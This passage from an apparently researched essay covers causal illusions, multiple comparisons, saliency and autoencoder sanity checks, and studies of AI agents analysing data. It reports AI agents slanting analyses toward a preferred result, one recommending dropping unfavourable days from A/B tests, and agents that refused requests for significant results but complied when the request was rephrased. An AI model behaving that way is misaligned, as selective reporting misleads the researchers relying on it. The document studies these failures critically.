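Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Flowers in the Attic*, found a less consistent link with schizotypy, which varied between faces and flowers and between the questionnaire's scales. They also cut the share of images that really contained something from half to a quarter, and the number of false alarms stayed the same. The two experiments had only 26 and 29 students, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Personality seems to somewhat affect how often people see things in noise, but a questionnaire score predicts little about any one person.

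### Crediting a useless remedy

A causal illusion is the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Suppose 100 people have the same illness, and 80 of them take a herbal remedy.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Psychologists measure the relation between a possible cause and an effect with ΔP ("delta P"), the difference that the cause makes to the probability of the effect:

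ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

Here ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, because people recovered just as often without the remedy. Yet people who see cases like these one at a time tend to conclude that the remedy works. They give the most weight to cases where the cause and effect occur together, and here there are 60. When the remedy and recovery are both common, many such cases will occur even if neither affects the other.

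| Patients who take the remedy | Patients who recover | Took it and recovered | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 15 | 0 |
| 80 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 5 | 0 |

A popular remedy for an illness that usually clears up by itself will have many satisfied users, even if it does nothing. Helena Matute, Ion Yarritu and Miguel Vadillo demonstrated the illusion that such a remedy works in *Illusions of causality at the heart of pseudoscience* (2011), using reports from fictitious patients about a treatment that made no difference. Participants rated the treatment lower when the reports included more people who had felt better without it. They also rated it lower when asked whether it had caused the recoveries than when asked how effective it was. Courses that teach people to check what happens without the supposed cause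 can weaken such illusions.

Some of the credit people give a useless remedy might be reasonable. With 80 users and 20 non-users, an observed ΔP of 0 has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, so someone who assumes that herbs may help but never harm could sensibly guess at a small benefit. But the margin is the same with 20 users and 80 non-users, so uncertainty cannot explain why people are more impressed when use is common.

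ΔP can also mislead when the people who take a remedy differ from those who don't to begin with. If the sickest patients take it, the remedy may help them a good deal and still show a ΔP of 0, because without it they would have recovered less often than everyone else. Medical trials assign treatments at random to make the comparison fair.

People who test a remedy on themselves often use it every time they are ill, so they have no untreated illnesses to compare with and cannot calculate ΔP. *Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) describes a classic study in which B. F. Skinner saw something similar in hungry pigeons. Food arrived at regular intervals whatever the birds did, and each bird increasingly repeated whatever it had been doing when food last came. The more often a bird repeated a movement, the more likely it was to be making that movement when food next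 arrived, so the coincidences became more frequent.

In *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control*, Oren Griffiths, Shehabi and colleagues had people press a button and watch whether a light came on. More superstitious people were more prone to the illusion that they controlled the light. Their superstitions may come partly from a general tendency to see causes, but they may also have learned to expect their actions to have an effect.

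### When false alarms pay

These mistakes may be common because they do little harm. In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle argued that when one kind of error has long been more harmful than the other, natural selection will favour minds that tend to make the less harmful one. Smoke alarms are designed on the same principle. Their makers accept that burnt toast will sometimes set them off, because failing to detect a fire would be far worse.

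Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko put the idea into a simple inequality in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009). Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Let p be the probability that the rustle means a predator, b the benefit of fleeing if there is one, and c the cost of fleeing. The animal pays c every time it flees but gains b only when the predator is real, so fleeing pays on average when

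p × b > c

If being caught is 100 times as bad as a wasted run, the animal should flee whenever p, the chance that a predator is present, is above 1%. At p = 2%, it will run from nothing 98 times in every 100. Fleeing is still the better choice, because the 100 runs do 100 units of harm and the two real escapes prevent 200. This is signal detection theory's payoff rule for setting a criterion, applied to evolution.

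The inequality is sound, but it concerns what an animal should do. An animal can run from a 2% chance of a predator in the grass without believing that one is there. Likewise, a patient can try a cheap remedy in case it works while thinking that it probably doesn't. Something else must explain why people come to believe in the remedy. Holding a few firm beliefs may be simpler than keeping track of probabilities, but nobody has shown that this is why causal illusions exist.

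The argument also leaves several experimental results unexplained. It predicts a loose criterion, but it doesn't explain why people high in schizotypy would be worse at telling faces from noise, if they really are. Nor does it explain why a useless remedy seems better when more patients take it, since the consequences of being wrong are the same for each patient. The argument fits badly where false alarms do serious harm. Van Prooijen and colleagues point out that supernatural beliefs can lead people with dangerous illnesses to see spiritual healers instead of doctors, and the cost c then includes the loss of proper treatment. A defender can reply that such losses were small when human minds evolved, because there was little effective medicine to miss. That may be right, but since nobody can measure those losses, it is too easy to choose values that fit whatever bias people turn out to have.

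### Does a loss of control create patterns?

A different explanation is that people see patterns because they need the world to make sense, especially when they feel powerless. The best-known evidence comes from *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008). In its six experiments, people who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, false correlations in stock market information, conspiracies and superstitious connections. The effect was weaker among people who had a chance to affirm their sense of themselves. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that the same motive lies behind all these kinds of pattern perception.

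Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments and found no such effect. Three measured magical thinking, two measured the tendency to detect a living agent where there was none, one measured belief in conspiracies, and one measured paranormal belief. To check whether the experiments were too weak to detect an effect, Van Elk and Lodder used Bayesian analyses, which compare "no effect" with "some effect" much as the likelihood ratio compares a fair coin with a biased one, and found that the data favoured "no effect".

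They also recalculated an earlier meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, and found strong signs of publication bias. This bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. The average of the published results then exaggerates the effect, and may suggest one where none exists. Even with this bias, the average effect in the meta-analysis was fairly small.

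The seven experiments don't repeat all six of the originals, and none of them tested whether people see false correlations in stock market information. Van Elk and Lodder mainly doubt one common technique, asking people to recall an episode from their own lives in order to change how much control they feel. A few minutes of remembering may do little to anyone's sense of control, whereas losing a job or living through a war might do a great deal, so the theory could still hold for serious and lasting losses of control. But the laboratory evidence that made the theory famous is now weak, and loss of control is not an established cause of seeing patterns.

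### Patterns and conspiracy theories

Van Prooijen and colleagues ran five studies to test whether people believe in conspiracy theories because they see connections that aren't there, as many writers assume. In the first, 264 Americans looked at 100 random coin tosses in ten sets of ten and rated how random or "determined" each set and the whole sequence seemed. People who saw the tosses as more determined also believed more in well-known conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.37), in a conspiracy theory about the drink Red Bull that the researchers had made up (0.44), and in the supernatural (0.38).

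One of the ten random sets, HTHHHHHHTH, was symmetrical and would have looked suspicious to almost anybody. The correlations were lower, between 0.23 and 0.33, when the researchers counted only the rating of the whole sequence. Because every sequence was random, the researchers could measure only false alarms and could not tell lower sensitivity from a looser criterion. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any rating scale, which would produce part of the correlation. Van Prooijen and colleagues mention a study by Sebastian Dieguez, Pascal Wagner-Egger and Nicolas Gauvrit that found no relation between conspiracy beliefs and how random people thought strings of two symbols were.

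A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Seeing patterns might lead people to believe in conspiracies, believing in conspiracies might lead people to look for patterns, or a third factor, such as a habit of trusting intuition, might produce both. In the second study, van Prooijen and colleagues tried to change pattern perception directly. They asked some of the 223 participants to search the coin tosses for patterns by intuition, and told the others that the sequences were random. They report an indirect effect, meaning that participants asked to search saw more patterns, and seeing more patterns was associated with stronger irrational beliefs. But the researchers randomly assigned only the instruction, not how many patterns each person saw, so the link between patterns and beliefs was still a correlation.

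In their fifth study, the researchers changed how much people believed in one conspiracy theory, and this affected how much they saw patterns in world events. Seeing those patterns then predicted belief in unrelated conspiracy theories and the supernatural. The first result, which is experimental, is evidence that believing a conspiracy theory can make people see more patterns, the reverse of the usual assumption.

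## How searching produces accidental regularities, and how to test a find

Anyone who looks in enough places will find spurious patterns, even if they see no faces in noise and had no theory beforehand. So will a computer program that reads every number correctly. Each extra place searched raises the odds of finding something striking by chance, and a report that lists only the finds leaves out how many places held nothing.

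### How false finds add up

Researchers usually test a pattern by calculating a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. By convention they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. Let α be this threshold and m the number of tests. If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is

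1 − (1 − α)^m

If no real effects exist, the probability that at least one of n independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one test, 23% for five and 64% for 20. Tests on the same data usually aren't independent, because the variables are related. People with high incomes also tend to have more education, for instance. This typically makes the true probability lower than the formula gives, but it remains above 5% unless the tests always give the same result. Statisticians call this increased risk of a false positive the multiple comparisons problem.

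The chance that a find is real depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose a researcher tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. On average, the researcher will find 8 of the 10 real effects, but 4.5 of the 90 false hypotheses will also pass. So 36% of the finds are false, even though only 5% of the false hypotheses passed. If only one of the 100 hypotheses is true, 86% of the finds are false.

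The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides α by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result's p-value must be at most 0.05% instead of 5%. This removes almost all false finds, but also most of the true ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of finds that are false. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k/m times the tolerated share of false finds, where m is the number of tests. That result and all those ranked before it count as finds. With 100 tests and a tolerated share of 10%, the tenth-smallest p-value passes if it is 1% or less.

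Both corrections need to know how many tests there were. Someone who has spent an afternoon looking through charts usually can't say.

### Choosing the target after the shots

In an old joke, a Texan fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and calls himself a sharpshooter. The same mistake is easy to make with the London bombing data, in which one of Clarke's 576 squares took seven hits. If the bombs fell at random, the probability that at least one square would take seven or more was about 3%. For a single square chosen in advance, it was about 1 in 18,500. Applying that second figure to a square picked out for its hits would greatly overstate the evidence that the Germans were aiming at it. Even 3% is too low for someone looking for clusters on a map, who could draw squares of any size in any position.

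Researchers can do the same thing without noticing. They have to decide how to measure something, which cases to leave out and which test to run. If they decide after seeing the data, they may prefer whatever makes the result clearer. They may run only one test, and so have no failed tests to correct for, but they would have run a different one if the data had been slightly different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example in which a few extreme points make an association highly significant in a linear analysis, while a test that uses only the order of the values shows no association. A researcher who hopes for an association has little reason to try the second test.

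Honest experts can reach very different conclusions this way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Looking at charts involves the same problem, even when people don't think of it as testing. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes a hypothetical researcher, Eve, who opens a new census dataset. She looks at a chart of gender and then one of salary, links the two, notices a difference and runs a test to confirm it. She deliberately ran only one test, but each chart she looked at beforehand was also a chance to notice something.

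Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often this misleads people. According to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021), the 28 participants were moderately experienced analysts. They used an interactive charting tool to look for reliable observations. The data was artificial, so the researchers knew which patterns were real, and over 60% of the reported insights were false. Testing the insights with a correction for every comparison the analysts had made by eye, including those that produced no insight, worked about as well as testing them on a second dataset.

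The 60% depends on how many real patterns the data contained, so it is not a general error rate for people who read charts. If only 4% of the patterns people examined were real, even formal tests with 80% power and a 5% threshold would produce 60% false finds. The correction worked once someone had counted all the comparisons, but people don't seem to make it in their heads. In the crowdsourced study *Odds and insights*, participants had incentives to be cautious but still controlled false discoveries less well than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Some ways of drawing uncertainty on the charts improved their decisions.

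### Testing a find

The most direct remedy is to write down the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data, which researchers call preregistration. A commuter who becomes suspicious after five late Mondays could predict that the next five will be late too. The 1 in 32 figure would then be correct, because no other weekday could have counted as a success. A vague plan offers less protection, because a commuter who predicts only that Mondays will be "worse" can later choose between counting late trains and adding up the minutes lost. Preregistration also doesn't prevent faulty measurements or misleading comparisons, since a researcher can plan those in advance too.

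Preregistration also assumes that the researcher can't see the results before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how LLMs undermine this. Suppose a researcher uses an LLM to judge from people's food diaries whether they ate less after some intervention. The first prompt shows no effect, so the researcher rewords it, changes the settings and reruns it until the result is significant. The researcher can do all this in private and then register the prompt that worked. The paper proposes registering the analysis for the next LLM, which nobody can have tried yet.

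Held-out data are useful when nobody knows how much searching took place. The researcher puts part of the data aside, searches the rest freely and then uses the part put aside to test only the finds. A false find passes this second test only 5% of the time. The table shows what would happen to the 100 hypotheses, assuming a standard two-sided test.

| Method | True finds | False finds | Share of finds that are false |
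|---|---|---|---|
| Test each hypothesis at 5% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Test each at 0.05% (Bonferroni) | 2.5 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Test each at 5%, then retest the finds on a new sample of the same size | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Search half of the original data, then retest on the other half | 2.6 | 0.2 | 8% |

A new sample works best but requires twice as much data. Splitting the original data finds about as many real effects as the Bonferroni correction and lets through more false ones, so its main advantage is that researchers don't have to count their tests. It also works properly only once, because a researcher who sees a find fail, adjusts the analysis and tries again is now searching the held-out data too. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that repeated use of one dataset can fit an analysis to its accidental patterns even when no single step looks wrong. Held-out data also cannot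 expose a fault that both parts share, such as the sickest patients having chosen the remedy.

A permutation test uses the data to estimate what chance would produce. The commuter shuffles the weekday labels on the record of late and punctual trains thousands of times and counts how often an equally strong pattern appears. The result will be close to 1 in 32 if only Mondays count, and close to 1 in 7 if a run on any weekday counts. The test has to repeat the whole search on each shuffled record. If the researcher leaves out some of the places where a pattern would have counted, the test will exaggerate the evidence.

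Shuffling is also a fair test only if, without a weekday effect, the late days could have fallen in any order. If engineering works delayed nearly every train for five weeks, every weekday would have a run of late trains. Shuffling would scatter the late days through the year, so those runs would look remarkable by comparison. The commuter would be right that chance alone didn't produce the run of late Mondays, but the cause would be the engineering works rather than the weekday.

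The lineup is a similar test for what people see in a chart. Software draws 19 charts from a chance model, often by shuffling the data, and places the real chart among them. Someone who has never seen the data then picks the chart that looks most different. If the real data contain only chance, that person has a 1 in 20 probability of picking the real chart, so a correct pick is evidence at the usual 5% level. The alternation bias does less harm in a lineup because viewers compare the real chart with charts that chance produced instead of with their own idea of what chance looks like.

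A viewer may miss a weak pattern among 19 other charts, so a wrong pick doesn't rule one out. A correct pick shows only that the real chart differs from the chance model, and the difference may be trivial, such as rounded numbers. The 1 in 20 probability applies to each lineup separately. An analyst who makes a lineup for each of 20 charts will get, on average, one correct pick by chance even if none has a real pattern, so reporting only the successes can present chance as a finding.

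### Explanations that also fit untrained networks

People who try to work out how an AI system reaches its answers are also searching, often through thousands of images, texts or internal signals. They need a chance model, and an untrained network can provide one because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are still random. If a method gives equally convincing explanations for an untrained network and a trained one, its explanations don't show what the trained network learned.

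*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, made this comparison for image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. In the paper's simplest example, a model multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. An explanation based on how strongly each input affects the output is just those two weights, so it must change when they do. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. A second check used networks trained on randomly labeled pictures.

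Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). With most of the others, the map for a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned to read digits or had been trained on random labels and did no better than guessing.

When a zero is the only object in a picture, any method that responds to edges will trace its outline, so a map that does this doesn't by itself show that the network attends to the digit's shape. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that single-object pictures can also make the checks on such maps misleading. In its tests, each picture contained more than one object, and different networks learned to identify different ones. Each network's maps then highlighted the object it had learned to identify and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Ordinary and guided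 backpropagation both passed, so the paper concluded that these checks gave no reason to prefer either method. It still accepted that an explanation must depend on the model it is meant to explain.

The same issue has come up with sparse autoencoders, which are used to find readable features inside an LLM. They approximate the model's internal activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can then look at the texts that activate a feature most and decide what it stands for. This is another way of choosing the pattern after seeing the data, because people can usually think of something that ten snippets of text have in common.

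*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues, reported that automatic scores of how interpretable the features are fail to separate trained transformers, the networks behind LLMs, from random ones. A random network may pass on enough of the structure in text for some features to be readable, such as one that responds to a particular word. So a good score by itself is no evidence that the model learned the feature, though the features of trained models may still be meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the autoencoders do better than random baselines.

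### Misreading a model's written reasoning

Many newer LLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it reads like a person thinking aloud. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences affect later ones. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the next part again. If the new sentence meant something different from the one it replaced, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

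Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. For each one, they saw a highlighted sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and no one reached 50%. Taking longer over a question didn't help. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 40% of them.

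In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. Readers had to find which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began a different one about what it should find first. Deleting the more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the distance, made no real difference, presumably because the distance was still in the problem.

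Readers who choose the sentence with the distance have misjudged what the model would write next, but they may still understand the arithmetic. Levy and colleagues measured changes to a single sentence, and a change of wording or order need not affect the final answer. Readers' accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so the average depends on which model they read. The experiment is good evidence that readers can't identify causes in such a text by following its apparent story. It is weaker evidence about whether the text gives a misleading account of how the model solved the problem.

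### AI agents that analyse data

AI agents can now load a dataset, choose a method, write the code and report a conclusion, which makes searching very cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted about 100 statistical models in 15 minutes for $1.68. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents may produce publishable claims faster than scientists can check them. How serious this is depends partly on whether agents search for a preferred result unprompted or only when asked.

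Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told each agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results, then chose one model to report. On the immigration question, agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report positive effects, while those with an anti-immigration belief tended to report negative ones. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

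The two sides began with almost identical results, but the results diverged over the rounds, and each agent's final choice widened the gap further. When an ordinary regression showed that immigration was associated with lower support, an anti-immigration agent recorded this as a finding. A pro-immigration agent attributed nearly the same result to differences between countries and tried another model. Miao and colleagues also ran a version in which they randomly broke any link between immigration and attitudes. A smaller gap remained, which only the agents' choices could have produced.

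Reading the final reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reported analyses, and most of the human experts who judged a sample passed 78% of it. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so their approval is modest evidence that the analyses were sound. They also saw only a description of the chosen analysis, from which even a perfect reviewer could not tell how many others the agent had rejected.

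Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues got a different result on the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies barely changed their average estimates. Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in five runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three, differences well within what chance would produce.

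Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao's agents also had to fit 100 models and report only one, which encourages selective reporting. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which hides any preference for a particular estimate. The studies also used different underlying models.

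Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex rose only from three runs to five. Claude Code seldom lowered its standards openly. More often, it didn't state in advance what would count as support, and it declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule. Preregistration can catch this failure if the plan says which results would lead to which conclusion.

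Bertran and colleagues found a similar difference between beliefs and instructions in 4,946 runs with four LLMs and three datasets. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged aggressive searching than when it called the hypothesis implausible. An AI auditor that could see the full record of each run rejected over half of the runs whose prompts asked for confirmation, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. The runs it accepted still differed widely. So there is strong evidence that agents slant an analysis when asked to, but mixed evidence that stating a belief is enough to make them do it.

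A slanted request can distort the conclusion even when the agent has nothing to search. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), a language model wrote 480 reports from a fixed summary of results under four kinds of instruction. With a neutral request, it almost never misinterpreted the results. When told to be brutally critical, it cast unjustified doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports. When asked for any sign of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 of its reports were wrong, mostly because they declared too confidently that there was no effect. Another language model scored the reports, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results still suggest that asking an AI to be harsh about a finding is a poor way to test it, since it may be just as harsh about a real one.

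Refusals offer some protection. Balani and Panda describe earlier work in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results as misconduct, but searched for them when the request was phrased as a way to report uncertainty. People also make such requests at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. Some experimenters asked the agent whether there was any seven-day period in which the new version did significantly better. Checking just the four separate weeks of a four-week test raises the risk of a false find from 5% to 19%, and the test contains 22 seven-day periods if they may overlap. In some sessions the agent itself recommended removing days with unfavourable results, though the report doesn't give the frequency.

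Agents can at least keep a complete record of what they tried, which human researchers rarely do. Miao and colleagues use such records to calculate an m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data. Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from that set, and t₀ the reported result:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

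An m-value compares a result with what other analyses of the same data would find, whereas a p-value concerns what the same analysis would find in other data. For the immigration question, the comparison set contained 4,392 analyses by agents with positive, negative and neutral beliefs. One human analysis had found a negative effect 12 standard errors from zero, far beyond the usual threshold for significance, but its m-value of 0.03 showed that the result was unusual among the analyses in the set. Overall, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had picked analyses at random from the set.

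Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that human researchers had good reasons to use methods the agents seldom tried. About 20% of the human analyses used methods absent from the agents' set. If most agents make the same mistake, the correct analysis will have a small m-value. The measure is therefore better at showing that a result depends on the choice of analysis than at showing which choice is right.

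The team behind the A/B testing agent now audits the records of finished sessions for searches across outcomes or time periods, exclusions added after the results were in, and tests that someone extended after seeing how they were going. The audit can't detect anything done outside those sessions, such as an experimenter trying the same searches with another chatbot.

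## Why people accept wrong answers from AI systems

Most people know that AI systems make mistakes. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, and only 2% said it never does. But in experiments, people accept most of the wrong answers that researchers plant. Recent experiments give some idea of what goes wrong when people with a question decide whether to ask a chatbot, whether to believe what it says, whether they now know enough to answer, and how confident to be.

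### Asking a chatbot and following its answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

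Each participant answered seven questions of this kind. Some could consult a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on a random half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
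| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if the answer was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

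These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 1.1. Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they needed a lot of evidence before they would reject one. Berger and colleagues found a similarly low d′, but their participants leaned towards rejecting the advice. Their study looked only at advice that contradicted a judgement the person had already made, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before working out their own answer.

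The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, although it includes questions on which participants never opened the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task, such as a multiplication, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but answered incorrectly 7% of the time.

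Shaw and Nave count all of the 73% as surrender, but they recorded participants' answers, not their reasoning. A participant who read the explanation, tried to check it and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. The experiments are strong evidence that people accept wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they do so without thinking.

Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them in the first experiment, but not in the second. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed 67% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. Participants without a time limit did little better, following 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, and the difference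 between the groups could be due to chance.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

A human adviser often hesitates, qualifies a claim or admits not knowing the answer. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the same research, points out that these signals prompt the listener to question the advice, and that AI answers contain few of them. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat a fluent, confident answer as authoritative and so examine it less closely.

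The suggestion is plausible, but Shaw and Nave's experiments didn't test it, because their chatbot never gave the same wrong answer in a hesitant form. A test of it would change the wording or length of an answer while keeping its content the same. Length could mislead readers much as fluency does, since a detailed explanation looks like a sign of knowledge, but an LLM can write one just as easily for a wrong answer. GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, gave reasons for whichever answer its hidden instructions specified.

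In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received flawed AI suggestions for improving their written proposals, and some had to explain why they accepted or rejected each one. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "it's reasonable". Some students repeated the AI's argument for the change without assessing whether it suited their proposal. Students may have had better reasons than the ones they gave, but repeating the AI's argument suggests that its wording had some influence.

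The kind of error also mattered. Most of the students who rejected a suggestion with an invalid conclusion had spotted the faulty logic, but students paid less attention to whether a claim was true when a suggestion contained a made-up one. A careful reader can spot a bad inference from the text alone, but has to know the subject or look it up to catch a made-up fact.

Even experts miss small errors more often than large ones. In a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, researchers planted wrong ratings among the correct ones (*EduPanel*, 2026). Experts detected 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

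### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can decline to give one, which is known as suspending judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

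The researchers wanted questions that an AI system would get wrong, so they asked about details that people seldom write about online. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all the questions incorrectly. In Study 1a, participants could ask the model directly. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, those who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. The table shows the results for participants who earned nothing extra for being right.

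| Study | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

In every study, people with access to AI almost never suspended judgement. They also gave fewer correct answers, even though they attempted more questions. The advice must therefore have led some people to give wrong answers when they would have been right on their own.

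In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so on average they were well calibrated. With AI, their average confidence rose to 75.9 while their accuracy fell to 10%.

Shaw and Nave found a smaller rise in confidence, from 65% to 77% in their first experiment. Some of that rise was justified, because access to the chatbot raised accuracy from 46% to 51% when averaged over its right and wrong answers. But in the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct.

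In both sets of experiments the researchers controlled what the AI answered, so sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, can't explain the results. Marcoccia and colleagues think a fluent answer lowers how much people feel they need to know before they respond. A person who relies on a model that guesses instead of answering "I don't know" may end up guessing too. But participants may have trusted the AI, or felt that a wrong answer would matter less if they hadn't come up with it themselves. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

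Interviews suggest that a confident wrong answer can also make people doubt what they already know. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one participant compared AI to a "gaslighter". Two others who had stopped evaluating AI output relied on it more when they got stuck. A few students' accounts can't show how common this is, but they fit the finding that people changed some correct answers to wrong ones after getting AI advice.

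### What payment changes

In Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues told half the participants that they would earn 10 cents for each correct answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one, and get nothing for declining to answer. Answering therefore earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect.

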